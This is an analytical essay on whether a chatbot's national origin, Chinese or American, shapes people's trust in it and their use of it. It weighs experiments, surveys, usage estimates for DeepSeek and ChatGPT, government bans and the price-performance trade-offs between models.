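### Being persuaded by a chatbot is not choosing it

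A chatbot's origin could still matter a great deal to whether people adopt it, even if it made no difference to how persuasive they found it. Liu and colleagues' participants were paid to talk to the chatbot they were given, couldn't switch to a rival, and had no reason to tell it anything private. In ordinary life, a person who dislikes the idea of Chinese AI never opens the app, so she never sees its arguments. And even someone who finds a chatbot convincing may not trust it with private information.

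Conversely, a programmer may think a Chinese model's views on politics are worthless but still use the model all day to find mistakes in code.

The trust ratings from before the conversation are more relevant to adoption, since people decide whether to try a chatbot at about that stage. The Chinese label should deter few people if they choose a chatbot based on functionality trust, as they plausibly do for translation or programming, and more if they choose based on human-like trust, as they might for advice about a divorce or an illness. Nobody has yet tested this by letting people choose between the two chatbots for different tasks.

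The experiment also leaves open whether using a chatbot reduces the suspicion. Participants rated the two chatbots about equally objective after the conversation, but Liu and colleagues measured human-like trust only before it and objectivity only after it, so they could not track a change in either. The result may not extend to real Chinese models, because GPT-4o ran both chatbots and real Chinese models may answer differently. An essay from the USC Center on Public Diplomacy uses the phrase "country-of-origin effect" for this separate possibility that American and Chinese models narrate the same events differently. A user who notices such a difference is no longer reacting only to the label, but also to the answers.

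### People use nationality as a clue to what a model knows

Across the four studies in *The Domestic AI Advantage*, people were more willing to adopt content from a domestic system when it was about their own country, but had no preference when it was about a foreign one. This is a narrower pattern than national feeling would predict, since that should produce a preference for domestic AI whatever the subject. *The Domestic AI Advantage* attributes the result to a common belief that a domestic system handles domestic matters better. The foreign system's disadvantage shrank when it made an effort to adapt to the country.

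People seem to have used the label here as a clue to quality, guessing that a local system knows more about local affairs, which is often sensible. This is good news for foreign companies, because training a model on Brazilian law is much easier than changing how Brazilians feel about China. It also suggests that experiments will find different effects of origin depending on the task. Liu and colleagues asked about surveillance and social media in general, where an American system has no obvious advantage in knowledge, and found no loss of trust in the Chinese chatbot's competence.

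Rivalry between countries seems to matter too. *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* (Cheng, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which messages about a threat to national technology made people feel less positive about a foreign AI system. In another, participants judged an identical model described as coming from their own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. Cheng concludes that origin matters, but the seminar abstract gives no effect sizes and doesn't name the country. It is probably China, because the project also covers online discussion of "a domestic hardware company under sanctions", which sounds like Huawei.

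The open-source label is useful because it belongs to no country. If people rate the domestic model above the other two and treat those two alike, they are favouring their own side. If they rate the domestic and open-source models alike and the rival's lower, they are penalising the rival. Researchers couldn't distinguish these two effects with only two labels, such as American and Chinese. The answer would matter to Chinese makers of open-weight models, who can fairly present them as belonging partly to a worldwide community of developers.

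An experiment on Chinese internet users also varied how much people thought about rivalry, but it did not vary the origin of any product. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, randomly chosen participants read a reminder of the contest with the United States over AI or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. They became more willing to share personal data with private companies. The increase was concentrated among men and people with a university education, which the paper takes as a sign that nationalism was responsible. Because the reminders were assigned at random, the experiment is solid evidence that news about rivalry can make people less cautious about their data. The evidence for nationalism as the cause is weaker, since men and graduates differ from other people in more than their patriotism.

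### What Chinese users think of DeepSeek and ChatGPT

Some Chinese users can compare the two countries' models from experience. Huang and colleagues surveyed 405 of them between February and April 2025. All lived in mainland China and had used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product in the previous three months, although reaching the foreign ones often required a virtual private network (VPN), a tool for getting round internet restrictions. Each person rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT from 1 to 5 on cognitive trust (in competence) and affective (emotional) trust. In the table, low and high trust in institutions mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

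| Type of trust and group | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, all users | 3.58 | 3.50 | +0.08 |
| Cognitive, low trust in institutions | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Cognitive, high trust in institutions | 3.81 | 3.62 | +0.19 |
| Affective, all users | 3.44 | 3.18 | +0.26 |
| Affective, low trust in institutions | 3.20 | 3.11 | +0.09 |
| Affective, high trust in institutions | 3.68 | 3.25 | +0.43 |

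DeepSeek's advantage over ChatGPT was small in cognitive trust and clearer in affective trust. It was concentrated among people who trusted Chinese institutions to handle AI, and these people also trusted ChatGPT slightly more than others did.

These results resemble those of the American experiment, where nationality affected trust in a chatbot's intentions but not in its competence. But Huang and colleagues didn't assign labels at random. Their participants compared two different products, and some of the questions were about the products' behaviour. One item for affective trust was about whether the model gave empathetic and specific responses, and one for cognitive trust was about whether it worked with few technical problems. A user who doesn't care where the models come from would still rate ChatGPT lower on the second item if their VPN kept dropping the connection, and DeepSeek higher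 on the first if they found its Chinese more natural.

Unreliable VPNs don't explain the link with trust in institutions as easily, because they are as unreliable for people who trust the government as for people who don't. Something about people who trust Chinese institutions seems to make them warmer towards DeepSeek. It might be the trust itself, as Huang and colleagues believe, or patriotism, the news they follow, or how much they use each model. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. The sample probably also understates the average Chinese preference for domestic models, because people who refuse to use foreign AI could not take part.

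In interviews for Melbourne Asia Review in early 2025, 17 of 20 regular AI users in Shanghai strongly preferred Chinese tools such as DeepSeek and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. Few gave technical reasons. A teacher said that using Doubao to prepare lessons felt "like supporting our own team". An office worker preferred to keep her data in China because, if it leaked there, she could seek protection as a citizen, whereas in the United States she wouldn't know whom to call.

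A graduate student used DeepSeek for most things because she suspected that ChatGPT passed data to the American government. But when she wanted to complain about her university, she used ChatGPT so that the Chinese government wouldn't find out. A lawyer trusted ChatGPT more on politics because it listed specific faults of the Chinese government, while Chinese models gave stock answers.

Twenty people in one rich city are too small and narrow a sample to show how common such habits are, and people asked to explain a preference may give a reason that sounds better than the real one. A patriotic reason is also the safe one to give a stranger in Shanghai. The interviews are most useful for designing experiments. The student's trust in ChatGPT depends on what she wants to ask, so an experiment that averaged over all her questions might find that origin made no difference to her. Researchers would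 need to vary the task as well as the label.

Some Chinese users talk about foreign AI in purely practical terms. *Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025), a study of university students, found that they chose between free and paid versions mainly by weighing the benefits against the price. Students who paid for ChatGPT thought it was good value because it helped with their studies. They are hardly typical, since they had already overcome the barriers to using it, but its foreign label was not enough to deter them.

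### Americans and Chinese each trust their own government

*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys of Americans and Chinese. Each public trusted its own government most and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology companies and research institutes in between.

The two publics ranked the two governments in opposite orders, which they would not have done if they had judged them on the same facts and by the same standards. So even without random assignment, we can infer that the answers must depend partly on who is judging. Loyalty to one's own side could explain this. So could the different news the two publics read, and people in China may also be reluctant to criticise their government in a survey. We can't tell from Li's data how much each contributes.

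The surveys are also about trust in governments. Li (2025) explains in an earlier summary, *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals*, that the question was whom people trusted to lead the global governance of AI. An American who does not trust the Chinese government to do this might still be willing to use a Chinese model such as Qwen to check spelling.

### Third countries need their own experiments

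Few experiments have studied the origin of AI, and those with a known location were done in China and the United States, where loyalty to domestic products is hard to separate from dislike of the rival country. In Brazil, where both countries' models are foreign, the loss of human-like trust that Liu and colleagues measured might be smaller, absent or reversed.

Researchers in Brazil could run the missing experiment simply, by describing the same chatbot to everyone and telling each participant, at random, that a Brazilian, an American or a Chinese company made it. The difference between the American and Chinese ratings would measure the effect of the two countries' images, and the difference between the Brazilian rating and the other two would measure own-country preference. If the researchers first asked participants what they thought of China and the United States, they could also check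 whether the Chinese label lowered ratings most among people who disliked China, as the national image explanation predicts.

The experiment would not need an unusually large sample. By a common rule of thumb, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations if each group has about 16/d² people. Detecting the American effect of 0.26 would therefore take roughly 240 people per label, or 720 for all three. Public First interviewed an average of about 1,200 people in each of its 15 countries, so a pollster could run the experiment in all of them by adding one short description and a few questions to an ordinary survey.

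## Do countries that think well of China or the United States use its AI more?

American chatbots received about 93% of visits to the main American and Chinese chatbot websites in August 2025, Wang and Siler-Evans estimate. The United States was more popular than China that year, but its ten-point lead in median favourability is too small to account for a lead of thirteen to one in visits. In spring 2026, more people liked China than liked the United States in 25 of the 36 places that Pew surveyed, so Chinese chatbots should be popular in most of them if people choose chatbots by how much they like the country that made them. Opinion of the two countries might still help to explain why Chinese chatbots do better in some places than in others.

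### Microsoft's estimates for each country

Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share in the second half of 2025 at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. DeepSeek use was low in North America and Europe and minimal in Israel and South Korea. Use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions.

These shares probably come from the same records Microsoft uses to estimate how many people use AI at all. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. They calculate what percentage of Windows users who share usage data with Microsoft visit AI services, multiply it by the share of the working-age population with a computer or tablet, and scale the result up to include phones.

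If 30% of a country's Windows users visit an AI service and 40% of adults have a computer, the method estimates that 12% of adults use AI on a computer. If phones carry 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers there, it assumes that 18% use AI on a phone. Adding the two and subtracting the people who probably do both (12% of 18%, or about 2%) gives 28%. More than half of that estimate depends on the assumption that people split their AI use between phones and computers as they split the rest of their web use. This is a particular weakness in measuring the use of Chinese AI, because a chatbot that comes with a Huawei phone never appears in records from Windows computers.

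The records are also thinnest in the countries where DeepSeek seems most popular. Misra and colleagues warn that they have limited data for Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. They pool countries with little traffic, so Nigeria and Ghana have the same estimate as Benin and Mali. Their published list of services includes DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but not Doubao or Kimi. If Microsoft used the same list for its later figures, its 89% figure for China is too high, because many people there use Doubao.

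A high market share can also mean few users. Only 8.0% of working-age Russians used AI in late 2025, by Microsoft's estimate, so a 43% share amounts to about 3.4% of them using DeepSeek. In France, 44.0% used AI. If DeepSeek had only 5% of the French market, it would reach 2.2% of working-age people, about two thirds of its reach in Russia. (The sum assumes that market share counts people rather than visits.)

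### Web visits and app downloads

Wang and Siler-Evans used website traffic estimates from the company Similarweb. They counted monthly visits from each country to seven American and 13 Chinese services, this time including Doubao and Kimi. Chinese services had more than 10% of visits in 30 of the 135 countries and more than 20% in 11. The Chinese services gained most in developing countries and in countries with close political and economic ties to China.

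Counts of website visits leave out phone apps, APIs and models that people run on their own computers. Leaving out models run locally mostly lowers the Chinese count, since the leading American models are not open-weight. Both counts also miss small African models such as Masakhane and InkubaLM, which an interviewee in the Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (2026) said are in use.

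App downloads make DeepSeek look much more popular. In the weeks after its release it became the most downloaded app in 140 markets, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025), and by July 2025 it had more than 125 million downloads. One of those markets was India, where only 23% of people had a favourable opinion of China in 2026. Many Indians evidently tried the app despite the country's low opinion of China. But download figures count someone who deleted DeepSeek after an hour the same as someone who still uses it.

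Much of the curiosity seems to have faded. The Chinese share of visits rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, then fell to about 7% by August. Visits to American chatbots kept growing, so DeepSeek must have drawn many people who also used ChatGPT or had never used a chatbot before.

### Use and favourability in eight countries

The table below combines the two kinds of evidence. The second column gives the difference between China's favourability and that of the United States in spring 2026. The DeepSeek column uses Microsoft's descriptions for late 2025, which are regional for every country except Israel and South Korea.

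| Country | More popular power (lead in points) | DeepSeek use | Working-age people using any AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | United States (62) | Minimal | 36.1% |
| South Korea | United States (17) | Minimal | 30.7% |
| Britain | About level | Low | 38.9% |
| France | China (9) | Low | 44.0% |
| Canada | China (11) | Low | 35.0% |
| Kenya | China (13) | High, as in Africa generally | 8.1% |
| Nigeria | China (15) | High, as in Africa generally | 9.3% |
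| South Africa | China (17) | High, as in Africa generally | 21.1% |

Countries that prefer China tend to use DeepSeek more, but the pattern is weak. Israel, South Korea and the three African countries fit it, while France and Canada don't. Canada and Kenya prefer China by almost the same margin, yet DeepSeek is little used in Canada and probably popular in Kenya. Something other than this preference must explain most of the difference in use between the two countries.

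Use of American AI matches opinion of the United States even less closely. Nigerians are almost twice as likely as Canadians to have a favourable opinion of the United States (63% to 33%), but Canadians are nearly four times as likely to use AI, and most of what they use is American. Differences in income and internet access explain much of this. Misra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between countries' rankings by income per person and by AI use. They estimated that, among people with internet access, 35% in Canada and 22% in Nigeria used AI in the first half of 2025. That gap is much smaller, but use is still higher in Canada, where fewer people view the United States favourably.

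Pew's survey did not cover Belarus, Cuba or Russia, the countries where DeepSeek has its highest shares outside China, so the comparison excludes them. Among countries friendly to China, there could therefore be a strong relationship between views of China and use of DeepSeek that this comparison doesn't detect. People in the three excluded countries also have the least choice of AI models.

### Where American chatbots are not on offer

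OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Iran or mainland China. Some people there use it through a VPN, but DeepSeek is free and works without one.

Distrust of ChatGPT, the leading American chatbot, is a poor explanation for what Russians use. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives net trust in ChatGPT for 28 countries, using Morning Consult surveys that ask whether people trust a brand "to do the right thing". Net trust was similar in Russia (+12.7) and Britain (+11.2), yet DeepSeek's share is 43% in Russia and low in Britain. Russians probably also trust DeepSeek more than the British do, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of availability.

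AI use can grow quickly when a good model appears in a market without ChatGPT, as it did in China. Misra and colleagues estimate that the share of working-age people there who used AI rose from 8% to 20% in the months after R1 came out. Chinese people's opinion of their own country can hardly have changed much in those months. They may well prefer domestic models, but models such as Ernie and Tongyi Qianwen were already available before R1, when far fewer people used AI.

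Restrictions are a weaker explanation for DeepSeek's popularity in Africa, because ChatGPT is available in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Microsoft points instead to DeepSeek's free service and to promotion by Chinese companies, including partnerships and links with telecoms services. It attributes the low use of DeepSeek in Israel and South Korea to established alternatives that meet local needs, but dislike of China would explain it equally well. Singapore could help show which explanation is better, since 73% of its people like China, 60.9% of its working-age population used AI in late 2025, and American chatbots are readily available. Heavy use of DeepSeek there would support the explanation based on China's image, while light use would support the one based on established alternatives.

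### Bans and limits on DeepSeek

Governments began restricting DeepSeek within days of it becoming famous, mostly over worries about data and security. Very few of the restrictions applied to the general public.

| Place | Date | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had left the Italian app stores a day earlier. |
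| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | The digital ministry told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use it. |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | The federal government banned it from government devices and systems. |
| South Korea | 15 February to 28 April 2025 | DeepSeek suspended new downloads on the privacy regulator's advice. The website and existing copies of the app still worked. |
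| Germany | 27 June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. |
| Czech Republic | 9 July 2025 | The government banned it from the state administration. |

In the United States, Texas and several federal agencies barred DeepSeek from official devices, but the public could still use it. Italy's data protection authority took action against an American app, ChatGPT, in 2023, and OpenAI withdrew it there for about four weeks.

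The bans on official devices can't explain low use among the public, because even a civil servant in Canberra could still install DeepSeek on her own phone. Italy's order went much further, but DeepSeek use was also low in France and Spain, which didn't block the app. South Korea's suspension might have had a lasting effect by frightening people away or by coming just when interest was highest. But it was over by the second half of 2025, and Microsoft still found minimal use there, even though people were free to download the app again.

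The effect of the Italian order would be hard to measure even with monthly visit counts for each country. DeepSeek had released R1 only ten days earlier, on 20 January 2025, so there was hardly any normal period for comparison. Researchers could compare Italy with Spain, assuming interest would otherwise have followed the same pattern in both. South Korea is a better case because downloads stopped and then resumed. If the suspension held use back, Korean use should have risen relative to Japanese use after downloads resumed on 28 April.

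Opinion of China may also have influenced the bans, since Australia and Taiwan have both had bitter disputes with Beijing. News of a ban may also put off people the ban doesn't cover.

### Phones, employers and languages

ClickOrlando reported a link between DeepSeek's popularity and its place as the default chatbot on Chinese phones. A plausible reason is that American sanctions have kept Google's apps off new Huawei phones since 2019, so those phones don't come with Gemini. But Chinese phones sell well in poorer countries because they are cheap, and people in those countries also tend to like China and to have less money for AI subscriptions. The correlation could therefore appear even if nobody used the default chatbot. A survey of Nigerians with similar incomes but different makes of phone would be much more informative, especially if it also measured their opinion of China.

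American companies benefit from defaults at least as much. Google puts Gemini on Android phones, and Microsoft puts Copilot on Windows computers. Since Android and Windows are common almost everywhere, these defaults can help explain why American AI leads worldwide, but not why DeepSeek does so much better in Kenya than in Canada.

Employers make a similar choice for their staff. An accountant in Lyon whose firm pays for Copilot will probably use it whatever she thinks of the United States. Microsoft's estimates may overstate the importance of employers' choices, because the estimates start from computer use, and Misra and colleagues point out that people typically use computers for work.

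Language has a clearer effect on how many people use AI than on whose AI they use. According to Microsoft, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored 16 on a test based on South Korea's university entrance exam, while GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The share of working-age South Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 37.1% in early 2026. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that accuracy on a general knowledge test in Japanese also rose, from about 50% with GPT-3.5 to about 80% with GPT-4o, and that the gap with English shrank from 20 points to nine. The number of AI users in Japan grew by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026.

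South Korea and Japan already liked the United States better than China before their use of American AI boomed, so that preference alone doesn't explain the boom. Use grew because ChatGPT became good at Korean and Japanese, although in South Korea that was not the only cause. Language is less useful for explaining where people choose Chinese models, since Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese developers had largely caught up in the number of languages they support.

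### Opinion of the United States fell while AI use rose

Following the same countries over time is a better test than comparing them at one point in time, because a country's language, alliances and dominant phone makers usually change slowly. Median favourability towards the United States fell from 54% in spring 2024 to 48% in 2025 and 36% in 2026. If national image matters a lot, that fall should have pushed people away from American chatbots.

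Users did not leave American services in the first of those years. Wang and Siler-Evans estimate that visits to the main chatbots rose from 2.4 billion in April 2024 to almost 8.2 billion in August 2025. American services received 93% of the later total, which is at least three times as many visits as they had in April 2024.

The second year is a harder test because opinion fell twice as far. Microsoft's figures don't separate American AI from the rest, but DeepSeek's share is low in Canada and Western Europe, so most of the AI used there must be American. The table shows six countries where opinion of the United States fell sharply. The trust figures are Laughlin's, and the last two columns compare the first half of 2025 with the first quarter of 2026.

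| Country | US favourability, 2023 to 2026 | Net trust in ChatGPT, April 2025 to April 2026 | AI users, first half of 2025 | AI users, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | −24 | −3.1 | 33.5% | 37.3% |
| Britain | −18 | +4.6 | 36.4% | 42.2% |
| France | −25 | +4.7 | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Germany | −30 | +4.5 | 26.5% | 31.1% |
| Italy | −29 | +3.7 | 25.8% | 30.2% |
| Spain | −25 | +4.0 | 39.7% | 44.2% |

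AI use rose in all six countries by an average of 5.0 points, the same increase as in the United States, where it went from 26.3% to 31.3%. If anger at Washington had driven many Canadians and Europeans away from AI, their use would probably have grown more slowly than Americans' use, but as a group it didn't. Canada's use grew more slowly than the others', by 3.8 points, but Germany's opinion of the United States fell further than Canada's and its AI use grew faster. Use kept rising in almost every economy in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Microsoft's latest figures.

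Part of the European increase could come from how Microsoft fills gaps in its data. Where few Windows users share their data, as in parts of Europe, Misra and colleagues mix the country's own figure with the world average. If a country's users share data at half the average rate, 40% of its Windows users use AI, and the world average is 20%, they would record 30%. If the world average then rose to 24%, they would record 32%, even though the country's own figure was still 40%.

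This probably did not hide a real fall in France. Estimated use there grew by about 17% of its earlier level, while world use grew by about 18%. If actual French use had fallen, the estimate could have grown that much only if nearly all of it came from the world average. Spain is less certain because its estimate grew by only 11%, but its actual use must have risen unless the world average made up more than about three fifths of the estimate.

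### Trust in American brands did not follow opinion of the country

Between April 2025 and April 2026, when opinion of the United States was falling fastest, net trust in ChatGPT rose in 12 of the 15 countries for which Laughlin gives changes. This is more surprising than the figures for use, because people might keep using a product out of habit or because they need it for work, but neither reason obliges them to tell a pollster that they trust it.

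The largest increase was in Indonesia, where net trust rose by 11 points to about +55, although favourability towards the United States had almost halved there since 2023. Net trust in ChatGPT is higher in Turkey (+38.9), where only 13% of people like the United States, than in Japan (+21.0), where 50% do.

Some of these changes are small enough to be chance. Morning Consult interviews between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand in each country, and with 700 interviews, chance alone could easily move net trust by eight points. But net trust rose in all seven European countries with a reported change, which would happen less than 1% of the time if nothing had really changed and the errors were independent.

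Trust in ChatGPT fell only in Australia (by 6.5 points), Canada (by 3.1) and the United States itself (by 1.4). Over the same period, trust in Gemini, which is also American, rose by 3.2 points in Australia and by 0.5 in Canada, even though Canadians have good reason to be angry with Washington. Britain, another English-speaking country that had cooled towards the United States, came to trust both brands more. These rises suggest that America's image does not explain the falls in Canada and Australia, and the American fall also needs another explanation. Unease about AI in general, which is common in English-speaking countries, could account for all three.

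Americans' trust in AI brands doesn't closely follow nationality either. Their net trust in DeepSeek fell by 1.5 points over the year, less than their net trust in OpenAI (2.2), Meta AI (5.0) or xAI (5.5). On scores adjusted for how many people have heard of each brand, DeepSeek and OpenAI are both among the 55 most distrusted of the roughly 3,200 brands that Morning Consult tracks in the United States, and xAI is the fifth most distrusted. About two thirds of Americans have no opinion of DeepSeek.

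Young Spaniards are much more likely than older ones to trust China to regulate AI, but they also trust ChatGPT more (net trust is +43 among those aged 18 to 29 and +28 among those aged 65 and over). In all but three of the 28 countries, people aged 65 and over trust ChatGPT less than any other age group does. Young Spaniards seem more open to AI and to foreign powers in general, rather than shifting their trust from the United States to China.

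### The same test for China

Opinion of China moved in the opposite direction, with median favourability rising by 13 points between 2024 and 2026. The Chinese share of chatbot visits jumped from 3% to 13% in two months, far too fast for a gradual change in opinion to explain, and then lost more than half of that gain by August 2025 while China's reputation kept improving. A new model and the publicity around it explain the jump much better. The share may have fallen because American chatbots grew faster, rather than because people gave up DeepSeek, since total visits were still rising.

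None of this rules out a modest effect of opinion. ChatGPT was improving quickly while opinion of the United States was worsening, and the better product could have attracted more people than politics drove away. Canadian use might have risen by six points instead of four if Canadians had still liked the United States. The averages could also hide a few angry Canadians who switched from ChatGPT to DeepSeek or Mistral, because a larger number of new users arrived. A pollster would have to ask the same Canadians, a year apart, what they think of the United States and which chatbot they used last week to find those who switched.

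## How far does a lower price outweigh distrust?

In July 2026, Fortune (2026) compared what AI companies charge developers for a million tokens (small pieces of text) of output, or roughly 750,000 words. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $50, which was 57 times as much as DeepSeek's V4-Pro at about $0.87. A company with a large AI bill would have to distrust China deeply to ignore that gap. But prices change faster than people's opinions of countries, and by October some American models cost less than their Chinese rivals.

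### Prices in late 2026

DeepSeek's low price did not last. In August it raised the price of V4-Pro's output to $3.96 at peak hours and half that at other times, Fortune (2026) reported. Meanwhile, American companies were cutting prices. In October Anthropic replaced its small Haiku model, whose output cost $5 per million tokens, with one whose output costs $0.50, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, according to *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026). Ramp economist Ara Kharazian had expected American firms to respond with price cuts.

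The table compares developers' prices per million tokens with scores from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently. Its Intelligence Index combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge.

| Model | Country | Input | Output | Score, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | $4.00 | $20.00 | 58 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | United States | $2.00 | $10.00 | 55 |
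| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | $2.00 | $10.00 | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | United States | $0.10 | $0.50 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (peak) | China | $0.30 | $1.20 | 32 |

GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same per token as Kimi and scores nine points higher. Haiku scores four points higher than DeepSeek and costs less, even at DeepSeek's off-peak rate of half the price shown. But Haiku's price rises fivefold for requests longer than 100,000 tokens, so DeepSeek is cheaper for very long documents. Nobody can download Haiku or Sol, so a firm that wants to retrain a model on its own records and run it itself has to choose an open-weight one.

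The Chinese models did better in the previous edition of the index, where Kimi scored 55 and DeepSeek 45, while Opus had the same 58. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of the index on private test questions or answers. Developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen, which may be why the Chinese models did worse, but the new tests also cover different work. A company whose work resembles the older tests could still reasonably consider Kimi a bargain. Estimates of the lag also vary. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models only four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

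Consumers rarely see these prices, because the main chatbots from both countries have free versions. Price matters when someone reaches the limits of a free version. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month in 2023, and a user who switches from a plan like that to a free Chinese chatbot saves the whole amount.

Ordinary use is cheap to provide. At developers' prices, 300 questions a month, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, cost about 11 cents with Haiku and 27 cents with DeepSeek at peak hours. American companies can therefore afford to match the price of a free Chinese chatbot for most people.

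### Why a cheap token can make an expensive task

A developer pays separately for the text a model reads and the text it writes, and usually gets a large discount on text the model has read recently. That discount matters most for agents, models that work through a long job in many steps and reread their instructions and files at each step. In tests, Claude Fable 5.2 read about 100 tokens for every token it wrote, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

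In spring 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, published prices for two models of similar ability. The last two rows of the table apply those prices to two imaginary jobs. The short job has 10,000 tokens of new input and 1,000 of output. The agent's job has 20,000 tokens of new input, a million tokens of repeated input and 20,000 of output.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
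|---|---|---|
| New input, per million tokens | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input, per million tokens | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output, per million tokens | $3.48 | $4.50 |
| Cost of the short job | 2.1 cents | 1.2 cents |
| Cost of the agent's job | 11.9 cents | 18.0 cents |

DeepSeek is 74% more expensive for the short job and 34% cheaper for the agent's job, so two buyers using the same price list could correctly disagree about which country's model is cheaper.

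This example assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, which real models don't. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 generated 43,000 tokens per task in June, compared with 24,000 for MiniMax-M3, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). GLM-5.2 was still the cheapest model at its level of ability, at about $0.46 per task. On a test of office work, however, Kimi K3 cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task, as Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports.

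The cost gap can still be very large when measured per task. In August, DeepSeek's V4-Flash cost about three cents per task and Claude Fable 5 cost $3.15, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese financial news report *机构Artificial Analysis：DeepSeek V4-Flash运行成本全球最低，仅为Claude Fable 5的1/105*. Claude Fable 5 therefore cost 105 times as much per task, while its output price was 179 times as high.

Failed attempts also cost money, and so does checking the work. Suppose each attempt costs c, a person spends k checking it, and the model succeeds with probability p. If a failed job goes back to the model until it succeeds, each finished job costs on average

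(c + k) / p.

A cheap model might cost $0.26 per attempt and succeed half the time, while an expensive one costs $5.98 and succeeds 80% of the time. Their total cost per success is the same when checking each attempt costs $9.27, or about 11 minutes of work by someone paid $50 an hour. If checking takes longer, the expensive model costs less per success. Software tests can check code automatically, which favours cheap models, but an expert has to check a contract or a diagnosis.

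### What the US government found in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 CAISI, a US government body, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One of the American models cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 tests. So, contrary to popular belief, DeepSeek was not the cheaper option for at least some buyers at the time. The government had a stake in the result, because it wanted American AI to win. The announcement quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates".

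CAISI reached a different result in 2026, when it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. The DeepSeek model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This finding is easier to believe because it didn't suit the US government. But CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the figures leave out the cost of failures. It also estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models.

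The comparison is out of date. After CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro by three quarters and then more than quadrupled it, and developers in both countries have since released cheaper models. The method of comparing what models of similar ability cost to finish the same work is still useful.

### Putting a price on distrust

Recall that S is what a buyer saves each month by using a Chinese model, and A is the most she would pay to avoid it. If the models also differ in quality, let Q be the monthly value to her of the Chinese model's better work, which is negative if its work is worse. She chooses the Chinese model when

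S + Q > A.

A conjoint experiment, with its randomly varied products, can estimate A. Researchers divide the effect of the label of origin by the effect of one unit of price. Suppose that in the imaginary Brazilian experiment the Chinese label lowers an assistant's chance of being picked by ten percentage points, and each extra real on the monthly price lowers it by 0.4 points. Then

A = 10 / 0.4 = 25 reais a month.

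A Chinese assistant that is 25 reais cheaper than an otherwise identical American one would be equally popular.

This is an average, so if only a minority objects to Chinese assistants, a discount of 25 reais may be too small for them and unnecessary for everyone else. Participants in the experiment also don't really pay, so they may give too little attention to price, which would make its effect look too small and A too large.

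### A small firm and a casual user

Suppose a firm uses Claude Opus 5.5 for 1,000 jobs a month, each as demanding as an average task in the previous edition of the Intelligence Index. Opus cost $5.98 per task in that edition, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* and *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* list costs of $2.11 and $0.26 per task for those models. Moving all the work to DeepSeek would cut the monthly bill from $5,980 to $260, so S is $5,720.

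Now suppose, using invented figures, that DeepSeek's extra mistakes would cost the firm $1,500 a month and that the owner would pay $1,000 a month to avoid Chinese AI. Switching would still save the firm $4,220 a month after the cost of the mistakes, well above $1,000, so it switches. If the owner would pay the same $1,000 however much the firm used AI, she should switch once it has more than about 240 jobs a month. A lower price should therefore outweigh distrust more often among heavy users, unless they also have more to lose from bad publicity.

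The result changes if the owner considers other American models. In the October edition of the index, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27 per task and scored 55, compared with $10.04 and 58 for Opus. At its lowest effort setting, Opus cost only $0.98, although its score fell to 35, still above DeepSeek's. Costs in the two editions are not comparable because the tasks differ, but the October figures are sufficient here. Running the firm's 1,000 monthly jobs on Sol would cost $1,270, so even a free Chinese model could save no more than that. If the Chinese model's mistakes still cost $1,500 more, the owner should choose Sol even if she has no objection to China.

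When a buyer moves from an expensive American model to a cheap Chinese one, we can't tell how much she distrusts China unless we know what the cheapest good American model would have cost her. In June, Lindy's founder described his choice as a simple business decision. The new Haiku and GPT-6.1 Sol came out months later, so the same decision might be less simple now.

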